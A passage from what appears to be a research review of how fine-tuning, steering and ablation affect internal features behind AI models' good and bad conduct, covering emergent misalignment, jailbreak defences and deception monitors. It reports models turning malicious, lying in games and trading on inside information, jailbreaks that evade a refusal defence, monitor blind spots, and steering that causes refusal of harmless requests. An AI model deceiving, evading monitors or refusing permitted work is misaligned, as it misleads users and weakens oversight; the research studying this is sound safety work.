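Fine-tuning seems to do both. When researchers fine-tune a chat model on bad advice, features for malicious and sarcastic characters become stronger, and features tied to the helpful Assistant become weaker. Strengthening the Assistant features makes the model behave well again, so good behaviour appears to be more than the absence of bad features. But suppressing a single Assistant feature in an ordinary chat model often does little to make it malicious.

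Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argue for enslaving humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts requested insecure code for educational purposes.

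Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned tests the hypotheses, because researchers can compare the model's features before and after it stops behaving well. The last column of the table reverses the usual labels. There, good conduct is the marked side, which post-training adds to a network that would otherwise misbehave.

| | Good conduct is an absent default | Good conduct is an active default | Good conduct is marked |
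|---|---|---|---|
| Features that rise with misalignment | Features for bad conduct | Features for bad conduct | None needed |
| Features that fall | None specific to good conduct | Features for good conduct | Features for good conduct |
| Strengthening the fallen features in the misaligned model | There is nothing to strengthen | Good conduct returns | Good conduct returns |
| Suppressing them in the original model | There is nothing to suppress | Good conduct breaks down, though not necessarily into malice | The model becomes misaligned |

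### Features that rise

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions per subject. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct answers did not.

To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each latent's average activation on 44 open-ended prompts, then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

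The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Many of the other nine activate on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

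Fine-tuning probably strengthens this latent because the latent helps the model predict bad advice. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its prediction error on every set of wrong advice, but raised the error on almost all of the correct advice. The latent came from the base model, so fine-tuning didn't have to create the persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical text with prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and found a few directions that separated the two. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.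 But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have stayed aligned because it had no bad behaviour to generalise.

### Features that fall

Wang and colleagues' main search covered only latents that rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the 1,000 latents that fell most in the same ranking. The study steered misaligned models towards each of these latents at every token, at 0.4 times the median length of an activation.

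Several latents made the models behave well again. Of the ten that worked best, five respond to advice or explanations and two respond to answers in question-and-answer text. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents.

The latent that fell most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. OpenAI labels it #-1 and calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other latents that restored good behaviour made answers less coherent. On web pages, it activates on instructional text written in a tone like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is stronger than any other latent in the SAE, and it is slightly active on many tokens of the reply.

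An active default would need a feature like this, which is on at the start of every assistant reply, whatever the user asked. Because the SAE was trained on the base model, chat training seems to have kept an existing feature for explanatory text and tied it to the chat format. This was one of the two possibilities the economy argument left open. Danilov and colleagues' filters could have discarded such a latent in Gemma 3 4B.

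The steering results are weaker evidence about what #-1 normally does. OpenAI steered at a fixed strength instead of returning the latent to its usual level, so the experiment shows that the latent can restore good behaviour, but not that its ordinary activity had been maintaining it. The latents for sad news and official documents are another reason for caution, because pushing a model towards almost any sober text might make it sound less like a villain.

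### Why restoring is easier than breaking

OpenAI also subtracted the latents whose activation had fallen from the original GPT-4o, but many of those that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to make it misaligned. The misaligned persona latents caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from a misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

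These results don't fit well with the default being the absence of a feature, because there would then be no feature to restore. If good conduct were the marked side, suppressing its features should have produced misalignment. The results fit better with a default that is itself an active feature, as long as losing that feature isn't enough to make a model malicious. A two-sided contrast could also explain the steering results, but the assistant latent is active in every chat, as one would expect of a default.

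The scoring counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, so a model that had merely stopped acting like an assistant would have scored zero. When OpenAI steered away from #-1, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and when it steered towards #-1, as clear, neutral and practical. Losing this feature therefore seems to change the Assistant's manner without making it malicious. The manner could be encoded by an active feature even if the lack of malice is encoded by the absence of one.

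Redundancy could also explain the asymmetry. Suppose a model has three protective features, any one of which is enough to prevent misalignment. Fine-tuning would have to switch off all three to cause misalignment, and restoring any one would reverse it. Suppressing only one in the original model would not cause misalignment. The table compares this model with one that has a single protective feature and misbehaves only when a separate malicious feature outweighs it.

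| | One malicious and one protective feature | Three interchangeable protective features |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Original model, one protective feature suppressed | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Original model, all protective features suppressed | Behaves well | Misaligned |
| Fine-tuned model | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Fine-tuned model, one protective feature restored | Behaves well | Behaves well |

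Only the third row distinguishes the two explanations, and OpenAI's experiments steered with one latent at a time. The number of latents that can restore good behaviour is what we would expect if protective features were redundant, but redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Adding a persona latent misaligns the original model even though its protective features are presumably still available.

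The comparison is also uneven because each group of latents was bound to do well on the task used to select it. Wang and colleagues selected the persona latents for their ability to misalign the original model, while OpenAI selected the assistant latents for their ability to repair misaligned models. The persona latents also did well at repairing misaligned models, but a fairer test would compare both effects across all 2,000 latents.

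### The same pattern in open-weight models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the rise of persona features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice, they picked ten latents that had risen and seemed relevant, including ones for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Setting these ten to zero reduced misalignment substantially but did not eliminate it.

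The same latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though by a smaller amount. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. If so, some of the model's good conduct would come from suppressing bad features, and part of what looks like an added feature would be the loss of that suppression.

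In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. They tested four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

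Strengthening a single feature that had fallen was often enough to restore good behaviour in models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Strengthened feature | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety and consent warnings | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

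Strengthening features that had risen also caused misalignment in the well-behaved models. Strengthening one jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But when Vetter and colleagues subtracted the persona features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2, the misalignment did not reliably go away. They only strengthened features in the well-behaved models, so they didn't test whether suppressing the protective features would make those models misaligned.

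There is better evidence of redundancy among the features that cause misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in a small set of latents during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subject areas. When they trained for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Good conduct may also be supported by several sets of features.

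### Attributing individual answers

A feature that changes a lot during fine-tuning need not cause the bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore looked for causes within a single misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer:

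δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's prediction error on the answer changes with the activation. The formula approximates the effect of replacing the latent's component with its average value. A high δ means the component made the answer more likely than its average value would have.

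The researchers then ranked latents by how much more they contributed to the bad answers than to the good ones. The top 100 included more latents that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than did the 100 whose activation had changed most. The highest-ranked latent responds to dramatic, emotionally charged political writing. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. A marked feature for bad conduct can therefore represent either a character or a general writing style.

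The method is poorly suited to finding a lost default. Suppose an assistant feature had a value of 1 in the original model and 0 in the misaligned one, on every prompt. If ā comes from the misaligned model, a − ā is zero along the feature's direction, so the method attributes nothing to the feature. If ā came from the original model, the difference would be −1. Strengthening the feature would make a bad answer harder to predict, so g·d might be 0.5, and δ would also be 0.5. The method would then correctly attribute the bad answer to the missing feature.

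### The case for erosion

Some researchers argue that fine-tuning only wears away the effects of earlier safety training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. A sample answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans had a high probability under the base and misaligned versions, but a much lower probability under the chat version. Giordani concludes that the misaligned model had returned to its earlier behaviour.

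A stronger persona feature could also produce this similarity. A base model can continue text in the voice of many characters, including violent ones, so it gives some probability to a violent answer. Making a violent character more prominent in the chat model would also make a violent answer more likely.

Giordani also measured activations along the line from the base model's average to the chat model's. In the deeper layers, the misaligned model moved back towards the base model. But this measurement ignores movement in any other direction. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the chat model at (1, 0) and the misaligned model at (0.6, 2). Measured along the line, the misaligned model has lost 40% of what chat training added, which looks like erosion, but the measurement leaves out that it also moved five times as far in a new direction.

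If fine-tuning fully returned a model to its base model's behaviour, the two should misbehave on the same questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this with several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the base model's. Across questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.30, so the base model's score accounts for about 9% of the variation in a misaligned model's scores. The base model has some influence, but the choice of fine-tuning data also matters.

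Wang and colleagues' experiments with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning misaligns a model by eroding its safety training. OpenAI had removed refusals from this model's training data and rewarded it for answering every request. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had little safety training to lose. But it was still a helpful assistant, so the fine-tuning could have weakened its assistant features.

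Erosion better explains some other failures. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how even fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken a model's safeguards, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this loss of refusal from emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference inside GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text sometimes made it incoherent and mildly misaligned, but the toxic persona latent was not very active.

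The speed of recovery suggests that any lost features are suppressed rather than destroyed. In Wang and colleagues' study, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and that seems too few examples to train an assistant from scratch. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly fast recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

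Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports how models answered a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised this to 48%, so much of the change came from fine-tuning in general. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

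Misaligned models also do not always take on a consistent villain's character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems. This second group may have gained features for harmful behaviour while keeping the Assistant's description of itself.

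## What does the asymmetry mean for steering and ablation?

If a safe behaviour is a default with no feature of its own, developers can promote it only by removing or blocking the signal for the unsafe behaviour. Refusal has its own signal, and developers can easily strengthen it, but models then refuse harmless requests too. Researchers have made models more honest by changing only the activations that look dishonest. Few of these results show whether a default has its own features, because most of the interventions would work whether or not it did.

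### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose honesty is the default and deception is the marked side. A model is about to deceive a user, and a researcher has isolated the direction that carries the deception signal.

| Intervention | Absent default | Active default | Two-sided contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mark | The model becomes honest, and subtracting more brings no further benefit | The model becomes honest, and subtracting more may push the honesty feature above its normal strength | The model stops deceiving but isn't properly honest |
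| Adding the default | There is no feature to add | The model becomes honest if the addition outweighs the mark | Both features are on, and the result depends on their strengths |
| Ablating the mark to zero | The model becomes honest if zero is close to the reference value | The same | The model stops deceiving, at best |
| Ablating the mark to its reference value | The model becomes honest, and answers that were already honest barely change | The same | The model stops deceiving but isn't properly honest |

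An absent and an active default differ only in the first two rows. Let c be the deception signal measured from its reference point, so that it is 0 in honest answers and 1 in deceptive ones. With an active default, the honesty feature could be z = max(0, 1 − 2c). Subtracting 1 from c in a deceptive answer raises z from 0 to its normal value of 1. Subtracting 2 lowers c to −1 and raises z to 3. With an absent default there is no z, so subtracting 2 instead of 1 only moves the activation out of its normal range.

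Leaving that range harms the output under any of the hypotheses. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of quality under strong steering by assuming that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the region of normal activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this account, since steering in a straight line gave outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the curved region of normal activations gave outputs close to them. Nonsense output after a large subtraction is therefore not evidence that the model's default is encoded as an absence.

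Steering a model toward its default behaviour by adding a feature is difficult, because an "honesty direction" computed as a difference in means may be only the deception signal with its sign reversed. Researchers need a feature found by another method, such as the assistant latent that OpenAI strengthened to restore good behaviour.

### Several ways to add a refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests the effect of adding a mark to requests that lack it. It computes 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too incomplete to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. The researchers steered along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table gives the range of results across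 the 11 directions.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

From strength 10 upwards, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The refusal rates without steering are less clear. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model had refused half of each group, yet at strength 10 the model refused far fewer than half of the benign ones. Many of the original refusals were probably unstable, since even at strength 0 Llama 3 8B refused only 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the benign ones.

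The directions differed most at moderate strength. At a strength of 30, the direction from requests for professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of benign prompts, while the direction from requests that treat it as a person made it refuse 38%. Doubling the strength of the treat-as-a-person direction raised its refusal rate to 66%, the same rate the direction from requests for help with crimes produced at 30. We would expect this if these two directions share a refusal component and the treat-as-a-person direction contains about half as much of it. At high strength, every direction supplies more than enough of this component, so the refusal rates converge.

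The refusals still differed in content. When steered along the direction derived from requests that treat it as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 refusals that the researchers classified. When steered along the direction for inappropriate topics, it cited safety or ethics in all 25.

The model stopped complying under all 11 directions, as expected if compliance is the default, but the study can't show whether compliance has features of its own. It kept only SAE latents that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, so a latent for answering would have scored negative and been excluded.

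### Changing only the activations that look dishonest

A fixed addition changes every token, including those that need no correction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared it with two methods that leave some tokens unchanged. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two prompts, one instructing the model to report truthfully and the other instructing it to deflect. They trained a classifier on the replies to find an honesty direction and a boundary between the two sets of replies.

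One of their methods moves any token below the boundary to a target value among the honest examples. The other reflects it to the opposite side of the boundary. Suppose dishonest tokens average 2 along the direction and honest ones 5, with the boundary at 3.5. In their simplest settings, the methods have these effects:

| Token's original position | Fixed addition of 3 | Move to target | Reflect |
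|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.3 | 6.3 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

All three methods made Llama 3.3 70B more honest when it was instructed to deceive. The fixed addition also lowered its scores on three tests of general ability and made it repeat itself more in long conversations. We would expect this if the addition pushes tokens that are already honest out of their normal range. Activation capping avoids this problem for the Assistant persona by leaving high values unchanged.

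Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in settings unlike the ones it came from. One was MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by instructing a model to be dishonest. Another was *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to lie to the other players (the crewmates). The researchers steered only the impostors.

| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | Move to target | Reflect |
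|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty score after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| *Among Us* games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In AuditBench, an investigating model tries to uncover a behaviour that developers have trained another model to hide. It succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases with the two selective methods as a tool, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

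The fine-tuned model became more honest than the original was without steering (56.3%). Removing deception could have done this without adding more of the default, because the original model was often dishonest on MASK. The *Among Us* result has another possible explanation, since moving tokens to the target also damaged Llama's general ability and the impostors may have played worse as a result. Reflection did much less damage, though, and the crewmates still won 80% of the games in which it was used.

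The target method caused damage in Llama because many tokens from ordinary tasks fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest and moved them a long way. Reflection moved them only slightly because they were close to the boundary. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved general ability.

A boundary halfway between the two groups leaves neutral text unchanged only if that text lies on the honest side. In the example, neutral text at 4.8 would be unchanged, but neutral text at 2.2 would move by 2.8. Llama's neutral tokens therefore seem to be evidence against honesty as the default. This contrasts with Long and colleagues' finding that neutral prompts closely resemble truthful ones in a smaller Llama, but their neutral prompt asked whether a statement was true. Also, the honest examples used by Herbster and colleagues are admissions of a mistake, so the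 direction found from them may partly represent admitting fault, which would be marked relative to ordinary text.

### When a failure means the wrong direction

Earlier attempts to steer models towards honesty worked poorly. Herbster and colleagues report that a previous study reduced dishonesty on MASK by 15%, compared with about 60% for their best method, and that an earlier study of *Among Us* found steering ineffective. They attribute much of the gap to the examples used to compute the direction and to the choice of layer. The earlier failures were therefore not good evidence that these models lack a signal for honesty or deception, since a better direction was available.

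Ablating refusal directions can mislead in the same way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that, on a common set of prompts that Gemma 2 9B normally refuses, ablating any one of the 11 directions changed at most 14% of the refusals. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 kinds together changed 81%. The small effects of the single directions don't show that refusal has no feature marking it, or that compliance needs its own feature to return.

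A direction can also have the wrong sign. In three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the difference in means pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. The absence of a feature would not explain why a direction reliably has the opposite effect. The researcher has found a direction that influences the behaviour, but has misjudged its sign.

Controls can also help researchers avoid mistaking a general disturbance for a specific effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with random directions of the same length, with directions computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and with directions that disturbed unrelated outputs equally. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the controls had almost no effect. The paper notes that even this result doesn't show that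 a direction is the only representation of the behaviour.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* treats adding a set of directions as a test of whether they are sufficient to cause a behaviour, and ablating them as evidence of whether they are necessary. A failed ablation may therefore mean only that the model can produce the behaviour in another way. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives an example in which researchers built steering into a model's weights and then fine-tuned it further. The fine-tuning reversed much of the effect on behaviour but almost none of the change to the weights, so it seems to have worked around the edit.

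Uneven results are also hard to interpret. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were easier to steer one way than the other along the same dimension. The easier side may not be the marked one, because a model's existing preference could also explain the difference. In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026), a model with a built-in control signal for sentiment reached the positive target 98% of the time and the negative one 88%. The positive target was easier to reach because it required little change from the default. With the control set to neutral, the model already gave "Good" a probability of 91.4% and "Bad" 3.3%.

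*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering along directions for traits such as sycophancy changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that reversing the steering roughly reversed the change. This rough symmetry seems to conflict with the prediction that subtracting a mark stops helping once the mark reaches its reference point. But a jailbreak prompt may leave the refusal signal just below the threshold, well above its value for an ordinary request. Steering could then move the signal either way, even in a one-sided contrast.

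### Adding a bad trait during training

Developers can also use the marked side to prevent a model from learning a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and computes a difference-in-means vector for it. Developers can subtract this vector after training to suppress the trait. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

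Suppose a set of training examples has a sycophancy level of 3 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to add the missing 3. Preventative steering adds it with a vector during training instead, so the model fits this part of the data without any change to its weights, and its sycophancy returns to 0 when developers remove the vector. Subtracting 3 after ordinary fine-tuning would have a similar effect on sycophantic replies, but it would push replies that had stayed at 0 to −3. Preventative steering never has to go below 0, and it needs only the trait to have a direction. It should therefore work equally well whether the default is encoded as the absence of a feature or as an active feature.

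Chen and Arditi continued this work in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They recommend the method because it preserves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, according to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026). Tang and colleagues tested whether it also preserves safety, using sycophancy and hallucination vectors on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B.

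Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its expression from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering only partly prevented this, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in every model, even at the highest strength. Subtracting the vectors from the original models brought both traits below 6%, usually with little loss of coherence. But those models had not been fine-tuned on the traits and had much less to remove, so we can't tell from these figures which method better suppresses a learned trait.

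The hallucination vector affected refusal more than it affected hallucination. The table shows how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded after fine-tuning on hallucinated answers.

| Model | No preventative steering | Strongest preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

After fine-tuning on sycophantic answers, the corresponding rates without steering were only 8%, 20% and 48%. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers weakens refusal and that preventative steering mostly counteracts this. A hallucinating model answers when it should decline, so the vector may contain a general push towards answering. If so, it would be a candidate for the answering feature that studies of refusal have rarely looked for. But each result comes from a single training run, and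 nobody has tested this interpretation.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Inoculation Adapters*, training models in nine set-ups on data that combined a desired trait with an undesired one. Preventative steering gave a better balance between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one than ablating the undesired concept throughout training. One possible reason is that ablation blocks one route to the undesired trait but leaves the model under pressure to find another, whereas steering adds the trait and so removes the pressure. The results varied a lot between set-ups, and the averages have wide margins of error.

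### Side effects on other behaviours

If all safe behaviours were one default, a change to one should affect the others in a predictable way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, found no such pattern. They steered three models on harmful requests, hallucination and social bias, using five methods, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They summarise side effects as

E = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

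where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering on each dataset outside the target. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, E is 10. Squaring prevents a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another.

Reasoning ability hardly changed, but losses on social behaviours such as sycophancy reached 76%. Making models less likely to refuse harmful requests severely damaged Llama 3.1 8B's moral judgements but had a negligible effect on Qwen2.5 7B's. The same change also made both models less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it. The absence of refusal is evidently a different internal state from the absence of honesty or of moral judgement.

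Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they were targeting. For harmful requests, this was as effective as steering every prompt without a filter for side effects, and it caused fewer side effects. Selective steering worked badly for bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. Like the honesty boundary, it depends on finding where neutral inputs lie.

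They compared ablation to zero with affine concept editing, which uses a reference value. Affine concept editing had more effect per unit of side effects when the target was refusal of harmful requests, at least in the two models with figures for both methods. For bias, ablation to zero did better in all three models. These results don't isolate the effect of using a reference value, because the researchers applied the affine edit at one layer and the ablation to zero at every layer.

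Side effects are also difficult to predict from the angle between two steering directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict this difference. In the same paper, directions more similar to the refusal direction did not have a larger effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that they did for some traits, and that removing the part shared with the refusal direction reduced the side effects.

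### Tying refusal to harm

Strengthening refusal everywhere produces refusals of harmless requests, so a better defence would strengthen it only where the model detects harm. *HARC* fine-tunes a model to connect the two signals. Let p be the cosine similarity between an activation and the direction for harmfulness or refusal, and let m be a chosen margin. For each direction, training adds these penalties:

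harmful prompt: max(0, m − p)
harmless prompt: max(0, p)

With m = 0.3, a prompt at 0.1 has a penalty of 0.2 if it is harmful and 0.1 if it is harmless. A harmless prompt at 0 or −0.2 has no penalty. Training therefore requires harmful prompts to have both marks, and harmless ones only to lack them. This creates a one-sided contrast with zero as its reference point, whether or not the original model had one.

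The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The researchers found that a model often represents harm while writing a harmful answer, even when a jailbreak has suppressed that signal in the model's representation of the prompt. Other parts of the training teach the model to refuse explicitly and keep its answers to benign prompts close to those of the original model.

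| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of four jailbreaks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Average score on general ability | 66.8% | 67.0% | 71.4% | 71.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama to 15.7% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 23.9%. The link between the two signals therefore seems to help the model refuse more selectively.

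The defence makes safety depend less on the refusal signal alone, but it still needs some sign of harm to start from. One of the four jailbreaks disguises requests as code, and these requests produced activations close to those of benign prompts. The defence reduced this jailbreak's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. The researchers did not test attacks designed with the defence in mind, and they found that retraining the model on a small number of examples can undo it.

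## Can a monitor rely on the absence of a warning feature?

The absence of a warning feature is good evidence of safe conduct only if the monitor catches most of the unsafe conduct that occurs in practice. If safe conduct has no feature of its own, a monitor can only look for signs of unsafe conduct, so it can't confirm that a response is safe. Current monitors for deception detect some kinds of lie almost every time and others hardly at all, so the lack of a warning is strong evidence against the first kinds but little evidence against the others.

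### What the lack of an alarm is worth

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 1% are deceptive. A monitor catches 60% of the deceptive responses and raises a false alarm for 2% of the honest ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest responses | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Share that are deceptive | 23% | 0.4% | 1% |

An alarm raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 23%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 0.4%. If r is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor catches and f is the share of honest ones that set it off, then

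odds after an alarm = odds before × r/f

odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − r)/(1 − f)

In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 30, and the absence of an alarm divides them by about 2.5. Eliminating every false alarm would make an alarm conclusive, but the probability of deception without an alarm would still be about 0.4%. To lower that probability, the monitor has to catch more of the deceptive responses. If it caught 90% of them, the probability would fall to 0.1%.

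This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every lie. Suppose it always catches one kind of lie, which accounts for 60 of the 100 deceptive responses, and never catches a second kind, which accounts for the other 40. Lies of the second kind make up 0.40% of all responses and 0.41% of the responses without an alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence against the second kind of lie, although it rules out the first.

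### Deception latents that stay inactive

SAE latents with labels such as "deception" are an obvious choice for a monitor. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested some of them in a game where lying helps the player win. They wrote a transcript of a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players have hidden roles, and made the model the secret leader of one faction. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The game has a law against lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

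In published SAEs for Google's Gemma models, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy activated reliably. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B also didn't stop that model from lying. The tool used for these adjustments could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some topics.

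The labels may be wrong. Another language model wrote them, and it could have given the label "deception" to a latent that represents betrayal as a topic. Such a latent might activate on a news story about fraud but not when the model itself lies. The lies could therefore have had a marked feature without a correct label, or they could have had no marked feature at all, for instance if the model treated lying as an ordinary move in the game.

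DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the latents' labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. Plots of the latents' activity clearly separated the responses that made the trade from the refusals. But in a parallel analysis of a smaller Llama model, the latents that differed most between the two groups represented securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data. Such latents might separate an honest trade from a refusal equally well, so the separation isn't evidence that they would detect deception.

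### Probes with uneven coverage

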